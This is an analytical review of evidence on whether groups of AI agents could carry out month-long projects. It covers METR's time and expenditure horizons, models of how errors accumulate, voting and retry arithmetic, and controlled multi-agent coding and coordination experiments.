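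This defence requires the gap between benchmarks and real work to stay about the same. Naam argues that it is growing, with agents at OpenAI managing only about 16 minutes of real work at 80% success. The gap might plausibly grow as tasks get longer. Lee points out that goals in a real workplace can change as people work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Both problems are more likely in a project that lasts months than in a one-hour task.

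The criticism of the human times is harder to assess because the known biases pull in opposite directions. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than an expert who knows it, which makes the horizons too long. But *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that METR gives people an eight-hour limit and counts only those who succeed. This leaves out people who would have needed longer, which makes the average time and the horizons too short. Most of the longest tasks were never timed, so their human times are only estimates.

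Marcus objected in 2025 to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all, since what is slow for a person may be easy for a machine, and vice versa. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes gives this objection some support, but over most of the range longer tasks do tend to be harder for AIs. In its study of other domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if this link was too weak, meaning that for more than half the models the odds of failure rose by less than a factor of 1.28 with each doubling of task length.

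In the later *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% reliability a low bar and notes that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. The chart also covers only software work, and he suspects that much of the recent progress came from harnesses and other added tools instead of better models. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the answer. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar.

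His point about harnesses matters less here, since a collective would have a harness too. Reliability is a serious problem, but how serious depends on whether the group can tell which attempts failed. If it can, it can retry them, and a 50% success rate is tolerable. Otherwise, even 80% may be too low for a project with many parts. METR's tasks come with software that scores the result, so they don't test whether agents could check their own work on a project without such software.

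METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involves other agents, and it thought that coordinating or competing with others would probably make a task harder. The time horizon also leaves out the possible benefits of working in a group, because METR avoids tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces, and extra agents help most with those tasks. A single agent's time horizon therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a group can do.

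### What agents achieve with a larger budget

A time horizon records only whether an agent passed, and it doesn't fix how much money the agent may spend. This matters for long projects, where people need to know whether more spending keeps producing more progress. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a second measure for this, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

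METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Each further improvement is hard to find but takes fairly little compute to check. At least one technique from the contest, an optimiser called Muon, has since spread widely.

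To estimate what progress costs when people do the work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and used a language model to estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

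METR then gave six models budgets of about $10,000 each to improve on the contest's 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the better models' changes were good enough to merge. He praised one low-level trick by GPT-5.5 but found many of the ideas unoriginal.

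At METR's price for human labour, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, so people would have achieved around three to four times as much with the full budget. A work-month at $150 an hour costs about $25,000, and the best agent stopped being cheaper than people at 13% of that. These results are more discouraging about sustained effort than the time horizon is, because the agents did well at the start but then levelled off, and a project lasting months requires continued progress.

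METR explains the pattern by comparing it to apple picking. An agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, just as a picker can reach only the low branches. It finds these quickly and cheaply, and further spending then achieves very little. Adding a second copy doesn't help much, because it can find only the same improvements, which the first has already made. If this is right, a large group of agents would also slow down, unless its members had different abilities or found new methods as they worked.

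The evidence is limited to a handful of runs on one problem. The agents had constant access to 32 expensive chips and ran experiments wastefully, so experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR expected a better harness to lower the cost but not to change the horizon dramatically or raise the final speed-up. The cost of human labor is also uncertain, and the runs don't measure what people could do with an agent's help.

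The contest itself differs from the research at leading AI companies. METR (2026) notes that the model being trained has only 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that methods which matter at that size may not matter above 100 billion. An agent may also look more inventive than it is if its training data already contained useful ideas. The models behind the agents are changing faster than any other part of the comparison. The two oldest models named made no real progress, while the two newest did, and METR ran the test before GPT-6 Astra came out.

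The measure works only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If that changed, the two curves might never cross, and there would be no horizon to report. METR writes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions, including those in many companies' safety policies.

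## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

METR's measurements are most dependable at a 50% success rate, on tasks that take people no more than several hours. A month-long unsupervised project is longer and needs a higher success rate, so forecasters rely on models of how failures build up. The simplest model gives a single agent a low chance of success. A group may do far better or no better, depending on whether its members make the same mistakes and whether they can recognise a wrong result.

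### A constant chance of failing

The simplest model comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant when work is measured in the minutes a person would need to do it.

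Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work. Its chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's is then 25%, and by the end of Wednesday it is 12.5%. The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% horizon:

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to some other success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

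Tp = T50 × log₂(1 / p)

For 80% reliability, the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

To complete a work-month project with 99% reliability, an agent would therefore need a 50% horizon of 167 × 69, or about 11,500 hours, which is nearly six working years. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double nine and a half more times. At four months per doubling, it would reach that length in about May 2029, two years later than the date for a work-month at 50% reliability.

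Ord's explanation is that a task consists of many steps, each of which has to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, despite having one adjustable number instead of two.

However, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent, and the measured ratios are lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Mythos Preview's ratio is about 0.2, and Claude Opus 4.5's is only 0.09. Any one of these differences could be noise, but every ratio is below the predicted 0.32. Agents fail more often on tasks shorter than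 their 50% horizon than a constant hazard predicts.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, κ (kappa), to let the hazard change over time:

S(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rises as the task goes on if κ is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. With κ at 0.7, an agent ten times further into a task is half as likely to fail in the next minute.

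In this model, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ). Mythos Preview's ratio corresponds to a κ of about 0.7, and Opus 4.5's to a little under 0.5. Hamilton's fits to the full data gave a κ below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. This consistency persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026.

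The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of curve. The second column gives the chance that an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a work-month project, and the other two give the 50% horizon an agent would need to complete one reliably. The last row uses the average slope from METR's study of other domains.

| Curve | Chance with a 16-hour horizon | Horizon needed for 80% | Horizon needed for 99% |
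| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 0.07% | 520 hours | 11,500 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 2.8% | 840 hours | 71,000 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 5.9% | 1,100 hours | 194,000 hours |
| METR's logistic | 12% | 830 hours | 34,000 hours |

A falling hazard helps an agent that attempts a task far beyond its horizon, because a few attempts survive the early stretch, when failure is most likely. But it makes high reliability harder to reach, since even short tasks include that stretch. The 80% column varies by a factor of two and the 99% column by a factor of 17, so any date for 99% reliability deserves little weight. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord found that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's. The data don't show which is right. Each fitted better for seven models, and Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000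 tasks.

A κ below 1 may also come from a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than from how an agent works through a task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, with a constant hazard on each. If half the tasks of every length are hard, the agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks, so the first hour seems to end 28% of attempts. It completes 25% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of eleven-hour tasks, so the eleventh hour seems to end only 7% of the attempts that reach it. The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant on every task, because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks and the success rate at those lengths depends almost entirely on the easy ones.

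Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works it out in full. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. When Zhao simulated tasks that had a constant hazard but varied in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the leading models.

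Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Two runs will usually end the same way if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but will differ more often if difficulty varies little and failures occur at random. In METR's public records, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five models in the older data set with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the runs suggested a rising hazard. This second result is fragile because it disappears in the newer data set when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR timed people. It also assumes that a ten-hour task behaves like a five-hour task that goes on for twice as long, and METR's data never include the same task at two lengths.

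### Whether κ improves with scale

Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size. Larger models failed less often overall, but their curves didn't become closer in shape to the human one. If this holds, bigger models will continue to have longer horizons without getting better at catching their own errors over a long task.

The evidence for this is thin. Hamilton estimated two correlated numbers per model from limited data, and the early models failed so soon that their curves contain little information. He called the result "a bit weird" and didn't want to overplay it. Opus 4.5 shows how noisy the estimates are. Ord expected it to have a human-like κ because its 80% horizon was low, but the fitted value was close to those of other agents, which left him "pretty puzzled". METR (2026) has warned that its results increasingly depend on modelling choices, and when it corrected its curve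 fitting in March 2026, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Zhao's argument suggests a simpler reason for the missing trend. If κ mostly reflects the spread of difficulty in METR's tasks, models of every size will have similar values because they were all tested on the same tasks. The human figure has a related problem because it pools people of different ability. As Ord pointed out, pooling makes the hazard appear to fall even if each person's is constant.

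Horizons could still grow if κ stayed constant. The ratio between the 50% horizon and the horizons at higher success rates would stay fixed, so they would all double together.

### From one agent to a hundred subtasks

A group of agents can divide a project into parts and repeat them, which isn't possible in a single attempt at the whole project. Suppose a project has 100 required subtasks and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets them all right in a single attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

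Now let three agents attempt each subtask and accept the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.9997

Raised to the hundredth power, this gives 97%. Tripling the work has cut the chance of failure from 63% to 3%.

Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model, because they have the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. If every failure is shared, the three agents are always wrong together and the project's chance of success stays at 37%. If half of each agent's failures are shared, the chance rises only to 60%, and adding more voters cannot raise it above 61%.

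METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Runs launched at the same time didn't agree noticeably more than others, although that test had little statistical power. The agreement probably comes from the tasks themselves, in which case starting a fresh copy of the agent won't remove it.

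Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If an agent succeeds on 40% of attempts at a subtask, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. If a checker can recognise failures, the group can instead retry until one attempt passes. The last row below assumes that retries are independent and that the checker never rejects good work.

| Arrangement for 100 subtasks at 99% each | Chance that the project succeeds |
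| --- | --- |
| One attempt each | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of failures shared | 60% |
| Majority of three, all failures shared | 37% |
| Retries, with a checker that catches 90% of failures | 90% |

By the same arithmetic, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard has a 0.07% chance of completing a work-month task. Dividing the task into 100 equal parts raises the agent's chance on each part to 93%, but its chance of getting all 100 right is still 0.07%. With a perfect checker that sends failed parts back, a collective would need about 108 attempts and would almost certainly finish. With a checker that catches 90% of failures, its chance of getting all 100 parts right would be 47%. If this is roughly right, a collective with good checks could complete month-long projects well before any single agent had a month-long horizon.

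Retrying and checking only partly address failures that the workers share. If the model can't do a subtask at all, retrying won't help, but the failed attempts at least show where the group is stuck, so it can ask a person or a stronger model. A checker that runs on the same model may miss the errors that the workers share.

The ten-day project by Nijkamp and colleagues had to check work without known correct answers to compare it with. A more capable model reviewed each piece of work, returned it with comments if it failed, and passed it to a stronger worker after a second failure. The agent also commissioned 30 adversarial reviews, which produced seven critical findings. One was that a planned rule for stopping an experiment would have compared the experiment with a temporary dip in its control. The tally doesn't include the faults that reviewers missed, which are needed for the calculation.

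### Two tests of long execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant from step to step. Each model received a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so only the execution could go wrong.

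If each step has the same chance of success p, the overall chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the achievable task ten times longer.

The models did worse than a constant rate would predict. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did on the hundredth turn. This is a rising hazard, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. Much larger models were nearly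 perfect when the history had no errors, but they still deteriorated when it did.

Models that reason before answering didn't have the problem. In a separate test that gave models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, so the figures are out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

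Two remedies that a group might use did less well. Majority voting helped only marginally when Sinha and colleagues gave it the same number of tokens as step-by-step reasoning. Asking models to recheck their totals helped some models at first but filled their context windows, and other models made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, because it removed old errors from view.

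Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took that last idea much further. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For every move, it made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

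It collected answers until one led every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, a required lead of k votes gives the right result with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is 99.9%. With one answer per move, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

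Even here, some errors were shared. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed on the same move. But in the full run, if the system had accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes would both have been wrong on far more moves than if errors were independent. MAKER discarded such answers because they often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or mixing different models to make errors less alike.

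Voting probably worked so much better here because each call began with a clean history and was almost always right. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the voters were copies of a weaker model, all given the same faulty history.

Most open-ended projects lack the features that made MAKER possible. The prompt contained a strategy that never had to change, and the division into steps was known before the work began. Each agent needed to know only the position of the disks, while research depends on the history of earlier attempts. Each move also had one correct answer, so a program could count identical votes, but two good experimental designs or two working programs will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues also calculate that the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each agent.

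Sinha and colleagues likewise call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Both experiments show that agents can carry out a very long plan if someone supplies it. The harder part of running a month-long project is choosing the plan and noticing when it no longer makes sense. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early trials in which agents also vote on how to divide a problem, but the problem was multiplying large numbers, which again has a single right answer.

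## Controlled experiments with groups of agents

Several agents tend to do better than a single agent using the same model when a task splits into largely independent parts, and worse when each step depends on the one before. The gains usually require several times as many tokens. On some hard coding tasks, the gains are also shrinking because newer models can do alone what an earlier model could do only with subagents.

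### One budget for every group

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of group, for a total of 260 combinations. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget stayed the same, so three agents in a group had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

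The groups differed in who could talk to whom. In an independent group, three agents worked alone and the software simply joined their answers. In a hub group, an orchestrator handed work to three subagents and checked their results. In an all-to-all group, three agents debated in rounds. A hybrid group combined a hub with some direct contact between subagents.

The table gives success rates averaged over the models. Some of the lowest scores are approximate because Kim and colleagues report them only as a change from the single agent's score.

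| Tasks | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (hub) | 55% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% (all-to-all) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (all-to-all) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (hub) |
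| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One subagent read the news and regulations, another went through company filings, a third looked at effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to work through these sources one after another and didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

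Crafting an item in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials into place, and craft. The hub group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the item, though only the third agent's work was necessary. Averaged over all groups and tasks, adding agents reduced performance by 0.3%, but results ranged from a 70% loss to an 81% gain.

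Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust result, but I would give it less weight. Their strictest statistical check confirms only that success is higher on tasks where single agents already do well. The finding that extra agents help less on such tasks has a p-value of 0.105 under the same check, so it could be due to chance. The rule also fails on the office tasks, where all-to-all groups improved on a single-agent success rate of 63%. However, it fitted 94% of the cases on the two software benchmarks. *MECoBench* (2026), which compared one and two agents in simulated physical environments, likewise found the largest gains among weak and mid-level models.

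Even if the rule is right, it doesn't count against using groups for month-long projects, because single agents rarely finish those and their success rate is well below 45%. The losses in Minecraft are a more serious warning, because many steps in a long project depend on earlier ones.

The paper's "error amplification" figures, 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for hub groups, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Groups in which agents checked each other made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent groups made 5% more, so checking seems worthwhile.

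Each attempt in these experiments had an average budget of only 4,800 tokens. A single agent spread this over about 7 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn, while a hub group spread it over about 28 turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. A collective doing a month of work would have a far larger budget. Kim and colleagues repeated only the web-search tasks with newer models, and there the best group raised scores from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash.

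### When the group can spend more

When Anthropic tested its research system in 2025, a group of agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. The group used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Its performance per token was therefore about half that of the single agent.

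A single agent might have used the extra tokens just as well. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that a group may mostly be a convenient way to use more tokens. Epoch AI replies that current models can't make good use of that many tokens in one context window, so the tokens have to be split between agents to be useful.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this on whole programs. They made Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work alone or let it start up to 20 subagents on the same model. In one benchmark, the agent had to write a Python library from a written description. In the other, ProgramBench, it had to rebuild an existing program and could run the original to compare results. In both benchmarks, the agent couldn't see the tests that scored its work, so it had to decide when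 it had finished.

On 30 random tasks from each benchmark, using subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as one with subagents. These results cover models up to GPT-6.1 Sol, and a smaller repeat with Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar patterns.

Groups helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, but much of the reason was that single agents stopped too early. On one task, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and the group passed 77%. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, the single agent reached 75%. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% without the instruction, and subagents added only 2 percentage points.

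Lyu and colleagues then had both arrangements keep working on three hard tasks until a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time ran out. This time the group overtook the single agent late in the run at equal cost, unless the group's code broke. The single agent kept making small edits to the same code as its conversation grew. Restarting it with an empty conversation gave faster early progress in every comparison, much as hiding old errors helped the models Sinha and colleagues tested.

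A chain of restarted sessions is much like a group whose members work one at a time. Some of the benefit people credit to teamwork on long projects may therefore come from fresh contexts, which need no coordination beyond a good set of files. But Lyu and colleagues also found that groups divided their code into more files and shorter functions. The group finished clearly ahead on the task where the single agent put nearly everything in one file, but the gap was small or reversed where the single agent wrote separate modules itself.

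These results cover only three tasks, and a long group run cost about $500 on average, compared with under $20 for a run that stopped when the agent judged the task complete. They are still the most relevant here for a month-long project, because the agents had time to get stuck.

### Two agents on one codebase

In the experiments described so far, the main agent could decide how to divide the work. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, fixed the division beforehand to test whether agents working separately could make compatible changes. For each of 652 tasks, they chose two features to add to an open-source codebase. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Either one agent added both, or two agents added one each in separate copies of the code and sent each other messages. A pair succeeded only if software could merge their changes and the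 merged code passed the tests for both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. They used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but failed because they hadn't discussed the values their code should use.

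Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance because a question went unanswered. Agents couldn't check each other's promises because neither had access to the other's copy of the code.

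On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to work. If each feature were as likely to work as in a pair, four agents would have succeeded 47% of the time, so the remaining drop to 30% would come from coordination.

The project repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and CooperBench (2026) gives these results:

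| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent adds both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents share code through git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member share a task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and an unstructured pair had almost closed, and a structured pair did best. But the harness had changed along with the model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to GPT-5.5. There are also no token counts for the runs, so the structured pair may have done best by using more tokens.

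The shared notes and the task list both improved results on a subset of tasks. The full arrangement passed 31 of 50 (62%), compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without the notes and 20 of 48 (42%) without the task list. Removing a set of rules for reporting progress did no harm. Under those rules, the lead had been spending turns getting the other agent to mark items as done.

Most of the remaining failures came from combining the two agents' work. In 32% of the unstructured pairs, both agents copied each other's changes and ended up with identical code, often losing one of the features. When a structured pair failed, the combined code usually didn't run. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), published nine days after the repeat, still led with the older finding that two models do worse than one, although for GPT-5.5 this is true only of the pair without a lead.

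### How groups fail

Cemri and colleagues had already tried to classify such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In an early version, human annotators reviewed 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks for running groups of agents and found 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The data set later grew to more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

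The failures fall into three classes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of them to problems in specification or design, 37% to misalignment between agents, and 21% to faulty checking of the result. Specification or design problems include an agent ignoring its instructions or repeating steps. Misalignment includes an agent withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. Checking fails when a group stops too soon or approves a wrong answer.

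These shares describe how groups fail, but they don't show that groups fail more often than single agents. A lone agent can also repeat steps, forget its instructions or stop too early. Only the 37% covers failures between agents, and even that class includes an agent drifting away from its task, which can also happen when an agent works alone.

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix the problems with clearer roles and better orchestration, and found that this wasn't enough. They argued that better base models wouldn't be enough either, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if its structure is bad. The May results from CooperBench fit this fairly well. With a newer model, an unstructured pair performed nearly as well as a single agent, but outperforming a single agent required a lead, a task list and shared notes.

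### Why a hundred agents don't finish a hundred times sooner

Even a group that never misunderstands itself runs into Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share f of the work can be divided among n agents and the rest has to happen in order, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 90% of a 167-hour project (one work-month) can be divided, a hundred agents working at human speed finish the divisible 150 hours in an hour and a half, but the remaining 16.7 hours of sequential work take as long as before. The total is 18.2 hours, a speed-up of about 9. A thousand agents give a speed-up of 9.9, and no number of agents can reach 10. If 99% of the work can be divided, a hundred agents give a speed-up of 50, so reducing the sequential part helps much more than adding agents.

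The law compares a group with one agent of the same speed. If each agent works at ten times human speed, the sequential work also takes less time, and the hundred agents finish in 1.8 hours. A group can also use extra agents to try more ideas in the same time. The formula leaves this out because it assumes a fixed amount of work.

The sequential part of the work usually includes planning, merging and the final check. In the May runs from CooperBench, the lead worked for another 2 minutes 12 seconds after the other agent had finished, about half the total time, and the structured pair took longer than a single agent. The unstructured pair was only 1.12 times as fast as one agent. By Amdahl's law, that is the speed-up from splitting about a fifth of the work between two agents. Working in parallel helps much more with research questions, and Anthropic reported that it cut the time for complex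 ones by up to 90%.

The formula also leaves out the cost of communication. A hub needs one link for each subagent, while all-to-all contact among n agents needs n(n − 1) / 2 links:

| Agents, not counting a hub | Links with a hub | Links all-to-all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

With three agents, the hub and all-to-all structures have the same number of links. This may be why Kim and colleagues measured almost the same number of turns for them, 28 and 26 respectively. Their main experiment therefore can't show how the two would compare in a large group.

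Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the total number of turns, which grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Doubling a group then multiplies its turns by 3.3, and ten agents would need about 157 turns where one needs 7. They conclude that on a fixed budget, groups of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own work. However, the curve averages over all the group structures, and in a separate test of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. I wouldn't use the curve to predict what a group of hundreds would do.

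A hub is limited instead by how much the orchestrator can read. If each subagent returns a report of 1,000 tokens, a context window of 200,000 tokens holds at most 200 reports. A larger group needs layers of orchestrators. A thousand agents in teams of ten would need 111 orchestrators in three layers. Each layer has to shorten what it passes up, so the top orchestrator may never see a detail that shows the plan is wrong.

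### Coordination that nobody planned

The forecast also covers groups that divide up their work without a structure from outside. Copies of one model find this particularly hard because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a game where two agents have to collect eight coloured balls in ten steps without messaging each other. If both choose the same ball, neither gets it.

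The pair never completed the game when randomness in the model's answers was turned off. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference. After each collision, both agents reasoned from the same facts, made the same new choice, and collided again.

Randomness helps a little, but less as the group grows. If N agents pick independently from K targets in the same way, their chance of all picking different ones is at most:

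(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If two agents each pick one of eight balls at random, the chance that they pick different balls is 87.5%. If ten agents each pick one of ten targets at random, the chance that they all pick different targets is 0.04%. Randomness also hurts performance in a version of the game where both agents have to pick the same ball.

Asking each agent to predict what the other will do has a similar weakness, because an agent predicting its own copy just repeats its own reasoning. In the version where the agents had to make different choices, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time. Riedl, whose work on emergent coordination Yuan and colleagues cite here, also argues that identical agents can't diverge without some external difference between them.

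Yuan and colleagues instead told each agent to work out from the shared situation how to divide the whole job, then take the part that matched its label. The success rate across their games was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other. In GovSim, a game in which agents share a resource they can exhaust, the total gain rose from 207 to 400.

Copies of a model can divide work without messages, but in these tests they had to be told how to think about the problem. The ban on messages also made the problem harder than it would usually be. When agents can claim items from a shared list, they choose at different times, and each sees different items left.

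### Trained and prompted teams

Nearly all these groups coordinated through prompts and software that people had written. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that this wouldn't last. Anthropic's research system had fixed roles and instructions on how many subagents to start. Epoch AI compared these to telling a model to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once companies trained models to reason. It argued that with enough computing power and trial and error, models could learn when to start subagents, how to divide a task and how to resolve conflicts. It expected major announcements about this kind of learning within a year or two.

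The argument for training is strongest where the right structure depends on the task. An agent can find out as it works whether a project is more like financial analysis or Minecraft, which a person writing a prompt can't know beforehand. Many of the failures in CooperBench also look fixable through training. Without being told to, the successful pairs sometimes agreed on roles, reserved particular lines of code or offered each other a clear choice between two plans. Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Reinforcement learning could reward habits like these, since automatic tests score the result.

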